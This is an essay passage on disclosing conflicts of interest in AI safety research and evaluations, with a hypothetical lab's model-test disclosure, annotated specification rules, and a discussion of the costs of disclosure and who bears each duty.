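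Navaie also sets out a disclosure ladder with four levels. Researchers can publish everything, publish it with dangerous details removed, share the sensitive parts only with vetted outsiders, or delay release until the risk has fallen. The ladder applies to material such as code, prompts and model weights, not to interests, so it doesn't justify delaying disclosure of a grant. A committee with at least one outside expert must approve each restriction. Its members sign a public log that records what kind of material they withheld and when they will reconsider.

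The requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work need only disclose their conflicts of interest, label their conjectures and keep a list of uncertainties. Those whose claims will be used to justify releasing a model have to follow all eight principles.

Navaie tried the scoring on eight influential papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the paper that introduced Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. He divided them into four groups by subject, and every group averaged 0.00 on full reporting. That principle covers negative results and the correction of errors as well as interests, and Navaie doesn't score interests separately, so the zeros don't show whether the papers disclosed any. The same papers averaged 1.00 on relevance to decisions, where 1 means "basic disclosure and some normative positioning", so several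 of them probably disclosed something and got a zero on full reporting because other items were missing.

The trial was also small. Navaie picked the papers to cover different kinds of research and scored most of them himself. A second person scored three, and the two agreed on 83% of 24 scores. Navaie discloses that the audit was done in-house and says the code isn't yet a validated intervention. He plans to run larger tests of whether scorers agree, then compare how well high-scoring and low-scoring papers replicate. Nobody has tested whether readers trust a high-scoring paper more, or whether they should, and his plans don't include measuring that trust.

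### A laboratory tests its own model

Larch's first attempt at a disclosure might be this:

> The authors work for Larch and may hold shares in the company. Larch is deeply committed to safety. These interests did not influence the results.

Readers knew the employer already. "May hold" doesn't tell them whether anyone does, the second sentence is advertising, and the authors can't know whether the third is true. A more useful version would be this:

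> Larch paid for this test of its own model, and all five authors work there. Four own shares worth more than a year's salary. The fifth, who scored the answers, owns none. The product team, which earns a bonus if the model launches by July, set the limit at 0.5% harmful answers before testing began. Larch's lawyers could delay this report by 30 days but could not change its findings. They removed 40 prompts about biological weapons from the published list, none of which drew a harmful answer. We tested the model without its outer safety filter, which outside researchers cannot do. Two earlier versions failed the same test, with 31 and 14 harmful answers. This version gave 6 harmful answers and 9 borderline ones to 2,000 prompts. It meets the limit on our best estimate, but not if borderline answers count or if the whole 95% interval must lie below 0.5%. A university team has all the prompts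 and can publish its results without our approval.

By Navaie's rule, the first version would probably score 1 and the second 2. More importantly, the second tells readers what to check. They have reason to question the 0.5% limit because of the bonus, and less reason to worry about the count because the scorer owns no shares. The two failed versions suggest that Larch may have adjusted the model until it passed this particular test, which no statement about money would reveal. The university team can investigate this by writing new prompts.

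The sentence about the lawyers matters because companies can use secrecy to hide bad news. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, accepts that public reports may need redactions but rejects removing findings merely because they are unfavourable. If some of the 40 missing prompts had drawn harmful answers, Larch should have kept those answers in the count.

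Readers who want to know how far the result is biased will still have to wait for the university team's figures.

### Annotating a rule in a specification

A model specification has no table of results, but its authors can disclose their values and interests in notes on each rule. Suppose Larch's specification contains this rule: "If an adult has been chatting for more than two hours, the assistant should suggest a break once, and should not end the conversation."

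| Note | What Larch writes |
|---|---|
| Reason | Some users lose track of time, but repeated reminders annoyed most people in our trial. |
| Value judgment | We put an adult's freedom to decide above protecting her from a habit she may regret. |
| Company interest | The rule benefits us. Ending conversations after three hours reduced renewals of paid subscriptions by 4% in the trial. |
| Rejected alternative | End the conversation after three hours. Our clinical advisers preferred this, and the product team opposed it. |
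| Test | In 600 simulated long conversations, the assistant should suggest a break exactly once and never end the chat. |

From the notes, a reader can see that the rule, which would otherwise look like a simple defence of freedom, serves both the value and the revenue. The rule is therefore poor evidence that Larch puts freedom first. The reader can also argue for the clinicians' alternative without guessing whether anybody had considered it. The test would probably catch a breach that happened in one in 200 long conversations, but it can't show why Larch wrote the rule.

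Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, want analysts to identify the kind of reasoning behind such decisions, such as that of a market, a profession or a state. They suggest methods such as counting telling phrases in company documents and interviewing staff. Larch's note on the rejected alternative would save some of that work, since it shows that a commercial argument outweighed a professional one.

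A company could invent a flattering reason for every rule, but inventing the 4% and the clinicians' objection would be riskier because employees who were there could contradict it. Lawyers will want to cut these details for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic already explain many of their rules, so they could begin by adding the rejected alternative to their explanations of the few rules that affect revenue most.

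### What disclosure costs

Larch's better statement is about six times as long as its first one, and most readers will skip it. Peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* ignored disclosures even when they arrived by email. Authors could print one sentence beside the main result, naming the interest or choice most likely to have changed that result, and put the rest in an appendix. Larch's sentence would be about the bonus and the limit.

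Templates save time but also produce boilerplate. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's innovation department, expects evaluators to use templates more and warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming. Navaie proposes that journals and funders check randomly chosen papers after acceptance, so that authors who filled in a form carelessly might have to explain it.

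Requiring researchers to reveal their religion, sexuality or politics in order to publish on a contested subject can expose them to abuse long after publication. Journals should instead ask how a researcher's values affected the analysis. A statement such as "We counted a missed risk as ten times as bad as a false alarm" tells readers more about the analysis than a biography would, and gives harassers much less to use. If a researcher has campaigned publicly on the issue, disclosing that adds little risk.

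Disclosing financial interests also raises privacy questions, especially for other people, such as researchers' relatives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* endorses a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly own its shares. An evaluation organization can apply this rule by asking its staff in confidence and publishing only how many people it kept off the project. If a shareholder stays on the project, giving the value of their shares as a range, such as "more than a year's salary", provides most of the information readers need.

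Some technical details have to stay secret. The same paper suggests giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. ISED also distinguishes between the developer, the public, and trusted bodies such as governments. These arrangements keep dangerous prompts and trade secrets confidential, but they don't justify hiding who paid or who could edit the report. A researcher should refuse a contract that forbids her to name the funder.

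Detailed disclosure can also get researchers into trouble with the company they study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe AI models may lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. Until outside researchers have that protection, requiring them to describe exactly how they accessed a model may silence some of the people with the fewest conflicts of interest.

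Disclosure is harder on junior researchers. A doctoral student seldom sees the contract between her supervisor and a company, so she shouldn't have to vouch for its terms. She also has less time for paperwork and more to lose if her disclosure angers a reader. Navaie recognises that his code could favour well-funded laboratories, and proposes shared testing tools, free computing time and money set aside for replication. Small evaluators need similar allowances, such as being able to use written protocols and signed declarations instead of a compliance department.

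### Who should disclose what

Each fact should come from whoever is in the best position to know it.

| Who | What they should disclose |
|---|---|
| Individual | Her own shares (as a range), payments, recent jobs and job negotiations, and the value choices she made in the analysis |
| Laboratory | Contract terms, who set the limits, how it pays and rewards the staff involved, earlier failed tests, and what access outsiders lack |
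| Evaluator | Its donors and clients as shares of its income, who could edit or stop a report, what it could not examine, and how many staff it kept off the project |
| Journal | The ties of its editors and reviewers, the checks it made on authors' statements, and any corrections |

Evaluators should disclose contracts as well as financial interests, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats freedom from commercial and contractual ties as a main strength of outside assessment. They also need to say when a company withheld evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would let them report that they had too little evidence for a verdict, so that a company couldn't pass by refusing access.

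Some evaluations never produce a report that could include a disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that contracts could let developers withdraw before publication, and METR has offered companies a way to withdraw silently. An evaluator could address this by publishing each year how many assessments it began and how many it published. If it began ten and published six, readers would know that the six might be the flattering ones, even without knowing which companies had withdrawn.

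Journals, unlike individual authors, can compare one person's disclosure statements across many papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors for disclosures several times during submission and to treat an undisclosed conflict like any other breach of publishing ethics, with penalties that could include retraction. Retraction would be harsh for a forgotten travel grant but reasonable for a hidden contract that let the funder choose the results. Journals should check detailed statements as well as suspiciously short ones, because disclosure may make some authors feel freer to exaggerate. No journal checks the reports a company publishes on its own website. The nearest substitute is an outside team with access to the report's prompts and the right to publish.
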